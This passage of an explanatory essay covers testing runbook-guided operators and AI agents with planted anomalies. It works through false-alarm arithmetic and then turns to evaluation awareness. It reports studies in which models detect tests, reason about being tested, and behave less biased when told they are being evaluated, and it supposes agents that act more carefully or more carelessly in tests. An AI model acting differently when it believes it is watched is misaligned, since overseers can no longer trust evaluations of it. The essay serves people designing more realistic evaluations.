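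But when all the planted letters were T's, students got better at finding T's and no better at finding O's. In an eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted more often. This is a serious problem for detecting off-script anomalies, because a team that keeps planting missing files may make operators better at spotting missing files and no better at spotting anything else. A varied set might make people look more widely, but Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes and couldn't test this.

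The evidence from real work is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the projection system compared with airports that hadn't, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't check which settings work best. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. This doesn't rule out a benefit for someone screening alone.

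Other remedies have worked less well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

### When one run in a thousand has an anomaly

False alarms matter much more in live operations than in a test. Suppose that one restart in a thousand has a real anomaly outside the runbook, and that operators have the hit and false-alarm rates from the invented test. In 100,000 restarts, 100 have an anomaly and 99,900 are healthy:

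| | Real anomalies reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runbook | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Runbook A | 60 | 2,997 | 2.0% |
| Runbook B | 60 | 23,976 | 0.2% |

Even without a runbook, more than 99% of the reports are false alarms. At an 80% hit rate, half of the reports would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.08%, which requires a sensitivity of about 4.0.

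Rates like one in a thousand aren't unusual. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. The earlier example of an open question at the end of a runbook assumed that 2% of restarts had an anomaly, and about one report in five was real. If only 0.1% of restarts had one, one report in 84 would be real.

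A second check can make the reports manageable. Suppose another agent reviews each report from operators without a runbook and passes on 90% of the real anomalies and 5% of the false alarms. Engineers would then get 72 real anomalies and about 500 false alarms, or roughly one real anomaly in eight reports. This assumes that the second agent isn't fooled by the same harmless messages as the operators.

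A higher threshold for reporting isn't always a fault. Operators without a runbook catch 20 more anomalies than those using runbook A, but they also raise 6,993 more false alarms. If catching an anomaly saves $10,000, the extra reports are worth having only if a false alarm costs less than about $29. If it costs more, the operators using runbook A are right to be more reluctant to report.

The calculation should also include errors on listed steps. Suppose runbook A cuts the share of restarts with such an error from 12% to 3%. Over 1,000 restarts, it prevents 90 errors, while the lower hit rate adds an average of 0.2 missed anomalies. Leaving aside false alarms, the runbook is worth having unless a missed anomaly does more than 450 times as much harm as an error on a listed step.

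### Tests that operators recognize

Planted anomalies can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of projected threat images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible artifacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A screener could score well on such images by spotting the flaws and still miss a real gun.

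Operators can also learn the planted anomalies, because people remember the ones they have met and tell their colleagues about them. An agent may forget each run, but the engineers don't, and they may keep revising the runbook until the agent catches every planted anomaly. The runbook then covers those anomalies, so they're no longer off-script. The team should reserve some anomalies for the final test and replace them afterward.

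A further difficulty with AI models is that they can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

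Those models were asked directly, but models also bring up being tested unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model reasoning about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence of how well the model was aligned. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

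Searching a model's reasoning for such remarks can't rule the problem out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six smaller models that anyone can download. All six models' internal activity differed to some extent between test prompts and real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of it.

A model can behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers added a sentence to their prompts saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the bias they were measuring in almost all the models.

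A test with planted anomalies probably understates the effect of a runbook. Suppose an agent catches 80% of anomalies without a runbook and 60% with one, but 95% either way when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, the team will measure 87.5% and 77.5%, a gap of 10 percentage points when the real one is 20. But an agent could instead be more careless in a test if it reasons that nothing it does there can cause damage.

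One remedy is to build tests from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 treated the usual tests as tests 99.72% of the time, compared with 5.12% for the replayed conversations and 5.38% for real use.

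The method is harder to apply to agents because their tools have to be simulated. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. Williams and colleagues also underestimated one kind of misbehavior by a factor of 21, apparently in large part because the replay didn't match the real environment closely enough.

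A team could still adapt this to its runbook by replaying the record of a real restart up to the point where the output appears, then adding the line about the missing data position. An unaltered replay of the same restart would be the healthy run. The planted line has to match everything else the agent can inspect, because an agent that opens the checkpoint folder and finds the file still there has good reason to suspect a test.
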